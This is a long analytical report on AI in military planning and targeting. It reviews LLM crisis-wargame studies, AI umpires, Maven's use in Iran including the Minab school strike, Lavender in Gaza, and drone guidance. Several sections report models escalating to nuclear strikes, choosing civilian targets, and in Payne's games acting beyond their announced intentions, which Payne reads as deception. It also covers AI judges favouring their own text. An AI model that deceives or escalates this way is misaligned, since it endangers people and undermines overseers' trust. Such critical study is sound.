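| CADET, graded plans | 0.4 person-hours against an estimated 16 | 4.2 against 4.4 out of 10 | Not measured |
| CADET, two teams of eight | Software team much faster | Judged comparable | Not measured |
| RAID | Poor enemy morale identified 10–15 minutes sooner | Half the error in predicted enemy positions | 75.5 against 72.3 in nine pairs of simulated battles; could be luck |
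| DASH 1 | Seven times as fast | Three times as many valid solutions; similar errors | Not measured |
| DASH 2 | 16 to 400 times as fast, depending on the account | Similar error rates; about 70% valid for one tool | Not measured |
| DASH 3 | Up to 90% faster | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people | Not measured |
| MASH | Five or six tasks an hour against one, by one officer's account | Analysis unfinished in July 2026 | Not measured |
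| Staff college, mission analysis | 2 hours for two students, about 5 for fourteen | 60% match with the human briefing | Not measured |
| Army War College, July 18 game | About 30 minutes before the team saw the flaw | AI plan exceeded the available resources | Team nearly lost; no score for a team without AI |

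## Language models as players and judges in crisis games

Most of these comparisons never measured an outcome, partly because playing a battle or a crisis to its end takes many people. When language models replace the human players, a researcher can repeat the same crisis dozens of times and change one sentence of the scenario between runs.

Researchers run crisis games with language models for two reasons. Some want the model to stand in for a human leader so they can study how crises escalate. Others want to study the model itself, because a military staff may ask it for advice. A model that behaved nothing like a human leader would be useless for the first purpose, but anyone who planned to take its advice would need to know about the difference.

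### One turn of a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models lead two invented nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more warheads and better technology, and the other has a much larger army. In one scenario they compete for the last accessible deposits of rare minerals. In the prompt, Payne warns the models that whichever side controls more territory when turn 15 ends will get everything.

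Each turn, the model first assesses the situation, including how reliable the opponent's past signals were. It then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it announces what it intends to do and separately chooses what it will actually do, which may differ. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, which range from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Each option has a value between −95 and 1,000 that is hidden from the models.

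The program then compares the two actions and moves territory towards the side that chose the higher one, in proportion to the gap. It also deducts losses from both forces. Any nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which replaces it with an action up to three steps higher. The opponent does not learn that the change was unintended. A side wins outright once its lead in territory reaches 5 points.

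OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won one mineral game after entering the last turn behind. On that turn, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and chose a limited nuclear strike, worth 450. Its opponent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had forecast a conventional offensive, worth 80.

### Twenty-one games

Payne's third model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

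| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached a tactical nuclear strike or higher | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Reached a threat to destroy cities or higher | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Action matched the announced one | 72% | 75% | 50% |

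The wins leave out games in which a model played itself. The next three rows count those games twice, once for each side.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, an account for general readers, Payne calls nuclear use "near-universal". That may overstate it slightly, because the count includes every option worth 450 or more, and two of those, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities. A side that only made such a threat would count as having used a weapon, and this seems to have happened a few times.

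All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it. The accident rule turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, a final warning and a series of tactical strikes, into all-out attacks.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The mildest action they took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 7 percent of actions. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the rules explain much of it, because they give a player who understands them little reason to concede anything. The side that escalates further gains territory, and territory decides the game. A side does not lose by destroying the enemy's capital, and civilian deaths do not count in the score.

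The scoring also affects how GPT-5.2's restraint is judged. When the model played itself without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne describes the model's behaviour in such games as pathologically passive, but a foreign ministry would probably consider 40 turns without nuclear use a success.

Payne also concludes that Claude practised a calculated form of deception. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, while at higher levels 60 to 70 percent of its actions went beyond what it had announced. Part of this contrast comes from the spacing of the scale. An action counts as a match if it falls within 50 points of the announcement. Low on the ladder, 50 points covers the range from limited border incursions to all-out conventional war. Near the top, most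 neighbouring options are at least 100 points apart, so a one-step difference usually counts as a mismatch.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. Half of these twelve games ended in an outright win well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 changed the most between the two kinds of game. Its median peak was 175 without a deadline, the level of moving nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one. It reached the level of a tactical strike in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude's peaks stayed about the same, but it won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one.

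Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one time frame can be dangerous in another. This is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one deadline game, according to the prompt, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, losing meant the end of the regime, and the prompt included advice to the leader to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

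The obvious test of this explanation is to play the same story with and without an enforced deadline. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike story in earlier rounds, when the program did not enforce the deadline. That supports the explanation, but Payne does not say how many of those games there were.

### Tests of targeting and invasion

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) looked at what models choose to attack. In each of 90 simulated air wars, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all now well out of date. Every turn, each country could pick three actions from a list of 30, half of them strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee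 camp.

All three models sometimes chose civilian targets, which breaks the legal rule of distinction. This happened at least once in about a sixth of Gemini's simulations, a third of GPT-4o's and two-thirds of Llama's. The choices also became more harmful as the wars went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians would die in a strike on each type of civilian and dual-use target. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

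In each simulation, six countries take three actions a turn for 14 turns, which makes 252 choices. Choosing at random would produce 42 strikes on civilian targets, while the models averaged between 0.9 and 3.5. The models mostly avoided these targets, but no headquarters could accept software that proposed bombing a refugee camp even once a week. An officer would notice such a proposal. The 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per simulation would be harder to review, because whether a strike on a railway station is lawful can depend on what the station is being used for that day.

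Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to choose them, and that the study has no human baseline. Officers given the same list might have chosen fewer civilian targets, or none.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini would choose to go to war. The model played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and scored each proposed invasion from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). Chupilkin used five stories and set each of seven factors, such as the chance of victory, to high or low. This gave 5 × 2⁷ = 640 versions, and Chupilkin ran each one 100 times.

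The average score was 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10, and the other costs had smaller effects. Chupilkin finds it concerning that expected civilian deaths had the smallest effect of any cost. But the scenarios set civilian deaths at either at most 5,000 or at least 10,000, and the invader's own military deaths at either at most 1,000 or at least 10,000. The two effects are not directly comparable, because a twofold increase will usually move a score less than a tenfold one.

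The question's wording also doesn't fit one of the stories. The question at the end of all five stories was whether to order an invasion of Country B, but in the story with the highest average score, 43, Country B asks for help against an invasion by Country C. The model presumably took the question to mean defending Country B, but on a literal reading it was recommending an attack on the country that had asked for help.

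Other models gave similar weight to most of the factors but very different scores overall. GPT-4o averaged 2 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 39. A ministry that switched suppliers could therefore get far more warlike advice on the same facts.

### Models compared with people

Two studies from 2024 shaped this research. Rivera and colleagues had models play eight countries in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes their main findings as early escalation and no predictable pattern in the decisions. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models'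 answers shifted when the scenario changed.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. The most useful newer comparison with people, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), had different results. It used four exercises that American universities had run with business students, on the Middle East, the Arctic, Taiwan and a wildfire. Each group of students had played one country or organisation and chosen one economic, one security and one political action per round. Six models then received the same briefing and options.

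In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, which is little better than chance. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students between 17 and 33 percent of the time.

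However, the models were not consistently more aggressive than the students. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' severity was in the middle of the range. This suggests that some escalation comes from how a crisis exercise develops, whoever plays it.

Each country had only one group of students, so we can't tell how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups would agree only 35 percent of the time, a model that agrees with the students 33 percent of the time is about as good a substitute for them as another group of students. Students are also poor substitutes for generals or ministers. Lamparth and colleagues used experts, but nobody seems to have repeated their comparison with current models.

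Newer models can follow a strategy for dozens of turns and use an opponent's record against it, but they have not become much more predictable. Jensen and colleagues, who work for the think tank CSIS and for Scale AI, which makes Donovan, tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. They asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time. In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the questions. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23 percent.

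These rates are far lower than in Payne's games, although both studies tested GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues asked models about a single decision with no score, while Payne's models had to beat an opponent over many turns. Researchers would need to run old and new models through the same game to find out whether models have become more or less warlike since 2024.

### Wording, stakes and escalation

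A model's move can reflect the prompt as much as any lasting tendency. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models played. A game may therefore remove caution that a military staff would encounter if it asked the question directly. But the staff could also remove that caution by presenting the decision as a game, since officers call their planning exercises games too.

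Small changes in wording can also affect what models choose. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. Seven models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though only the country's name had changed. This could be prejudice or a fair estimate of how North Korea would behave, and the test can't distinguish the two.

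In Payne's games, Gemini wrote of projecting "an image of unpredictable bravado", which Payne treats as part of a "madman" personality. But the profile of the leader Gemini was playing had already described him as unpredictable and his decision-making as "intuitive with bravado". Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it led. That is a good argument that the roles don't explain everything, but quotations from the models are still weak evidence of their character because they may repeat the language of the profiles.

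People also play differently when nobody can die. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames are more likely to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human suffering. Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with that of real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Those leaders were not playing for points, so the fair comparison is with officers who play the same text game under the same scoring. If the officers also used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the finding would mostly reflect the game rather than the models.

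A count of a model's escalatory moves is a useful warning, but it does not measure the quality of the model's decisions, because escalation is not always a mistake. An adviser that never recommended force would get a perfect score on a test of restraint but would be no help to a country under attack. In Payne's games, models lost when they showed restraint and often won when they escalated. Nuclear threats rarely made the opponent back down, however, and the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after nuclear-level actions.

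Forecasts are easier to grade because the next turn shows what the opponent did. Claude's forecasts of the opponent's action missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also tended to forecast more restraint than its opponents showed. Researchers could ask human players for the same forecasts and compare the errors. So far the models have predicted only other models' actions, which may be much easier or much harder than predicting those of a frightened head of government.

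### AI as the umpire

In a crisis game, someone has to decide whether a threat worked or an ally changed sides, whereas a physics model can calculate whether a missile reaches its target. Prussian wargames of the 1820s used tables and dice to decide outcomes, but by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgment because the tables were too slow. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested what happens when an AI acts as umpire under different rules.

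Epstein used 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about an AI security incident. The players followed a fixed script. For each action, the player claimed a chance of success, and the umpire turned it into a number that a 20-sided die had to reach. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the umpire. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the action needed 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so it succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, required 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

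The AI umpire was much more consistent when it had less freedom. When it started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, rerunning the same AI changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes, compared with 14 to 16 percent when it set the number itself. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same AI, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

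An evaluator who checked only the success rate would have missed most of these changes. A panel of four AIs reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Such reversals can still change what a game appears to show. One of the exercise's four published findings depended on 15 rulings, and that finding changed in some of the games every time Epstein reran a judge.

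The AIs also gave no useful warning that they were unreliable. The panel's members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. They also didn't disagree with each other more on the cases where the panel departed from the rulebook than on the other cases.

Epstein helps run the organisation that produced the exercise. The test measures consistency but can't show which rulings were right, because no human umpires ruled on the same actions. A rulebook can give the same bad answer every time. This one added to the die roll for each argument in favour of an action and subtracted for each argument against, so a player could improve the odds by listing more advantages. The US Army's staff college found that AI umpires can have a similar weakness with detailed prompts.

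### A judge that shares the player's training

An inconsistent umpire makes a comparison noisier without favouring either staff. Shared training between the umpire and one staff's software is more serious because it can favour that staff every time. Suppose one staff plans by hand, another uses a language model, and a model from the same family decides whose plan works. Epstein cites research showing that AI judges prefer text they produced themselves, and that the preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. Epstein also cites research showing that AI judges favour longer answers, which would help a staff whose software writes at length.

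The judge may also share the player's mistakes. If both models wrongly treat a missile as effective through thick cloud, the player will plan to use it and the judge will rule that it hit. A human staff that correctly avoids the missile gets no credit and may lose the game as a result. Epstein's players were scripted, so the experiment could not measure this bias, and its size in military games is unknown.

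Even a small bias would matter, because AI games are easy to repeat and more games would make a false result look more certain. Suppose that both staffs' actions deserve to succeed half the time, but the judge passes 55 percent of those written with help from a model in its own family. With about 1,570 independent actions from each staff, evaluators would have an 80 percent chance of reporting a statistically significant advantage that does not exist. At 42 actions a game, as in Epstein's exercise, each staff would need to play fewer than 40 games to produce that many actions.

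A judge from another company is an improvement but may not be independent, because companies train their models on much of the same text, including the same writing on strategy. Solopova and colleagues found only moderate agreement among six models from six companies, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Including the students lowered this to 0.39. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign of shared training, but it is too small to be conclusive.

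Evaluators can remove some of the bias by rewriting both staffs' plans in one style before anyone judges them, as CADET's researchers did with their planning tables. This hides who wrote each plan, but it doesn't remove any shared mistakes. To catch those, officers would have to rule on a sample of the same actions without seeing the AI's verdicts.

Giving the judge less to decide also helps. Epstein recommends using fixed rules to settle whatever a program can check, such as whether a force has enough fuel, and reporting how much of the score depends on the judge. If that share is 15 percent, even a completely biased judge can change a simple total by at most 15 percent. That could still reverse a close result, such as RAID's three-point lead.

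## What wartime use shows

In a real war, the enemy and the terrain determine the result, so an AI umpire can't bias it as it could in a wargame. But the armed forces that keep the records decide which ones to publish. The longest public record of AI in targeting concerns Maven, an American system.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Its early software searched the video for objects such as vehicles and flagged them for a person to check. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of this work, covers most of the steps from detecting a target to striking it.

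*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the recent use of the AI targeting system. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications in a single picture of the battlefield. Users can ask for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by importance. For each strike, the system then proposes a unit, munitions and a direction of attack. After the strikes, it processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. From late 2024, Anthropic's Claude did part of this work. Since its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over.

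*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a version of the Maven process in which analysts review the images that the software highlights, officers choose targets, and the chain of command approves each request to strike. A unit then fires, and analysts examine the damage. Maven is therefore a decision support system, and any de facto delegation would come from what it filters out or from how little time the reviewers have.

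Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then, and a less accurate system can still be useful if it searches more images. Suppose a day's images show 100 missile launchers and analysts have time to check a tenth of the images. They would find about eight launchers, while software that searched every image would find 60. But analysts would have to separate those 60 from the false alarms, and the published figures don't include a count of these. Probasco found that soldiers sensibly switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy dropping.

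### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adapted Maven for directing artillery and air strikes in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled short-notice targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. It had more than 2,000 people, while the corps used about 20.

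Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets processed, the minutes spent on each, or the share that turned out to be correct. Only the number of people is clearly counted, and that is only a process measure. Outsiders could not easily check the rest because the exercises were classified. When DefenseScoop (2023) reported on one of them, it could not see the scenarios or the technology.

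The head count also depends on who is counted. The 2,000 seem to include people who supported the Iraq cell from elsewhere, while the 20 are only the corps's targeting cell. At least 21 companies helped to build the software, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Even if another 180 people supported the corps's cell, it would still have needed only a tenth as many people as the Iraq cell. The saving is probably large, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is a factor of ten or a hundred.

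It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI. Before Maven, the staffs that coordinate army fire had no easy access to satellite images. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that the best computer vision is worth nothing to analysts who have to work with slides and eight disconnected screens. This is a notable concession that much of Maven's value lies in ordinary software that puts everything in one place. A fair baseline would be a modern cell with the same satellite images and single screen but no AI, and Probasco describes no such test.

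Army leaders hope that Maven will help a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided the decisions equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision, while a single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds. Many dismissals may need only a glance, but properly checking a building's current use takes far longer.

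### The pace of strikes on Iran

The American air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to White House figures that Klare cites, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

Stanley credited Maven and a related data system with enabling these strikes and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also said that coordinating targeting across the region now takes hours instead of weeks. The two figures may describe different steps, but Stanley defined neither. In the statement, Stanley gave no error rate or figure for civilian harm, yet treated it as settled that such warfare works and considered only how to expand it.

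The number of targets struck measures how active a force was. It also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how well Iran could defend itself, and a larger staff without AI might have supplied just as many targets. American commanders have a stronger argument about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that the tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". If a damaged air defence unit is back on the target list within minutes, its crew has less time to repair or move it. This could be a decision advantage, and analysts could test it by comparing how quickly Iranian units recovered after strikes that used Maven and strikes that didn't, but Stanley's statement doesn't include those figures.

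### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts range from about 150 to 175.

The building's history is the best-established part of the case. The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, but satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances and a painted sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency data that Central Command received still labelled the building as a military target, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry.

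People had several chances to correct the record. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, describes an analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note that never reached the people planning the strike. The targeting software also carried warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN officials ignored these warnings for "expediency".

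Accounts of the part AI played conflict:

- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also relies on sources who blamed people.
- Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment in which the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but still calls AI's role unclear.
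- In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon investigation. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) summarises its findings as outdated intelligence, late satellite images and excessive trust in AI.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) sets this beside the view of the retired general David Petraeus that a person made the final decision.

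All of these could be true at once. If the record called the school a naval facility, software could have ranked it highly and an officer could have approved it, both relying on the same wrong label. A staff working by hand from that record might have made the same mistake, so Minab doesn't prove that AI made targeting worse. It is still a serious failure for Maven, which is meant to combine sources. Semafor notes that a fair amount of public information showed a school there, and that satellite images showed the new walls and entrance. Nobody combined this evidence in time. A staff reviewing 1,000 suggestions a day also has less time to check when anyone last looked at a building.

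The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so outsiders don't know whether Maven proposed the school because of the old label or for some other reason, what warnings the reviewers saw, or how long they spent on it. They also don't know which official, if any, accepted the risk of using intelligence that was years out of date. Skipping the check was negligent if the reviewers had ten minutes, but if they had only ten seconds, the decision was effectively made by the software and whoever set the pace.

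Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the checking software works from fresh images, but it will confirm the same mistakes if it draws on the same database.

Members of Congress discussed such risks on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), they warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The pace of the Iran campaign lends that warning some support, but none of the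 witnesses represented the Pentagon, which holds the records that could confirm or refute it.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

The most detailed public claims about review times concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. At one stage, they said, it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name early in the war, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army had adopted the lists after checking a sample and finding them about 90 percent accurate.

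At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 90 percent were correct, some 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on it, and the 20 seconds don't include planning a strike. But nobody can check in 20 seconds whether a person belongs to an armed group, so if the officers' account is right, the army in effect delegated that judgment to the AI on a very large scale.

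The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to verify each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a rule can require an independent check that busy officers don't carry out. Timed records of each approval would show which account was closer to the truth, but the army hasn't published any. The officers were anonymous and few, although several described similar practices.

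Their account also contrasts with the algorithm aversion that *Black Box Warfare* found among Israeli military personnel. But the participants in those experiments weren't working through thousands of names during a war, and that pressure may override the reluctance people show in calmer settings.

Israel has also measured success by the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war a machine had produced 100 a day, a rate several hundred times higher. But an army that speeds up that much may be accepting less important targets or weaker evidence, which a count of targets does not measure.

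### Steering drones in Ukraine

The clearest gain comes from a much narrower task, steering a drone through the last few hundred metres to its target. Ukrainian pilots fly small explosive drones by video link, and Russian jamming often cuts the link at this stage, when the drone is low. Some drones now carry software that can finish the flight without the link. The pilot chooses a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it, and the software then only has to keep the vehicle in view and steer the drone into it.

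In a March 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of drones at 10 to 20 percent when pilots steered them by hand and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous guidance. At the midpoints, a unit needs about seven drones per hit without autonomous guidance and fewer than two with it. These are rounded estimates, not counts from flight logs, and units may have used the better drones on easier targets or given them to better pilots. But those biases would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large. There is also a good physical reason for the gap, since autonomous guidance doesn't need a link that jamming can cut.

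This evidence is stronger than the figures from Iran because crews fly the same kind of mission with and without the software, often on the same front, and a hit or miss is usually visible within minutes. It supports delegating the last stretch of the flight, but not letting the drone find its own targets, which is much harder. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because Russian equipment is camouflaged.

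### The missing baseline

Somalia offers the nearest thing to a comparison between American strikes before and after Maven, whose image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
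| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with only 64 strikes in the earlier period, chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

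Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes. These changes could explain the whole increase, or Maven could have contributed by finding more targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) rightly finds no evidence that AI reduced harm, but the counts don't show that it increased harm either.

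To separate these causes, analysts would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that didn't, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. It has good reasons to keep some of this information secret, since an enemy who knew what the software missed could hide better. But secrecy also means that outsiders mostly learn about the successes officials announce and the failures journalists uncover.

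### Errors that come to light late

Shabibi also describes an American raid in 2019 on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

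The public learned of Maven's part in this strike only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so for seven years anyone counting AI-related errors would have left it out. The type of error is also unclear. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of detection accuracy would have counted a success. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as hostile, and Shabibi doesn't report whether the software played any part in that.

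The Minab strike came to light quickly because it killed so many children in a town where others could film the damage. Investigators may never learn of a strike that kills one family in a remote place. Dividing the one well-known disaster by the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would therefore give a meaningless error rate of less than 0.01 percent. For a reliable estimate, investigators would need to examine a random sample of the strikes, including those that drew no complaints.

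### What war adds to the games

Operations still test things that games and simulations mostly leave out. COA-GPT had perfect information about the enemy and the best DASH 3 tool had cleaned-up data, while the planners of the Minab strike worked from a record about ten years out of date. The same software could have scored very highly in an experiment with perfect data, because the weakness lay in the information it received and in who was responsible for correcting it.

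Real enemies also choose countermeasures to suit the system they face. If software recognises tanks by their outline, crews will cover the outline, and if a drone relies on a radio link, the enemy will jam it. The evidence for Ukraine's guidance software is persuasive partly because the software proved useful while Russian forces were already trying to stop the drones. Its advantage could shrink as they adapt, so a success rate from one year may not hold the next.

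Games also provide little evidence of how officers act when a delay might get people on their own side killed. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, officers skipped a check that the software had prompted them to make. In Scarlet Dragon, where a wrong choice would have meant hitting a practice target, soldiers had enough time and calm to notice that an algorithm was failing and switch it off.

Software analyzes the sixteenth hour of drone video as reliably as the first, while human analysts tire, so its advantage over them should grow as a campaign goes on. Experiments that give a crew an hour to solve a set of problems will understate that advantage. But the people who check the software's suggestions also tire. An officer who questions one target in ten on the first day may question one in a hundred after five weeks, and measuring performance by the number of targets struck would make this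 look like an improvement.

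## From a measured advantage to a grant of authority

An AI tool may beat a human staff on average, but the official who approves it also needs to know how often it could make a fatal mistake. Testers usually estimate this by counting serious errors over many trials, and a good system often makes none.

### What a clean record supports

If a system's true rate of serious error is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n, so after n clean trials testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. They need about 300 clean trials to support a claim that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the system makes one serious error during the trials, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and testers need roughly 470 trials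 to support the 1 percent claim.

Good systems often fail this test. A system that errs in half a percent of cases has half the error rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Bad systems can also pass if they get enough attempts. If a supplier submits ten versions that each err in 1 percent of cases, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one completes 300 trials without an error, so testers need to report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

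The trials must also be independent, and reviewers must notice the errors. Twenty decisions in one exercise share the same weather and map, so one wrong database entry can spoil all of them. If reviewers spot only half of the serious errors, 300 apparently clean trials support a serious error rate below 2 percent instead of below 1 percent.

### When the trials are simulated

Few military tasks come up often enough for 30,000 live trials, so most of the evidence for very low error rates has to come from simulation. Suppose a system completes 30,000 simulated trials without a serious error, and analysts check the simulator against 100 live cases and find that it represents all of them well. By the same rule, up to 3 percent of live cases could still contain something that the simulator leaves out. If the system failed in all of those cases, its real error rate would be just over 3 percent.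 Analysts could have established a limit at least that low from 100 live trials without a serious error, using no simulation.

The system probably wouldn't fail in all of them, but we can't tell from the simulated trials how many it would get right. Comparing the simulator with another 900 live cases could lower the limit to about 0.3 percent, while another million simulated runs would barely change it.

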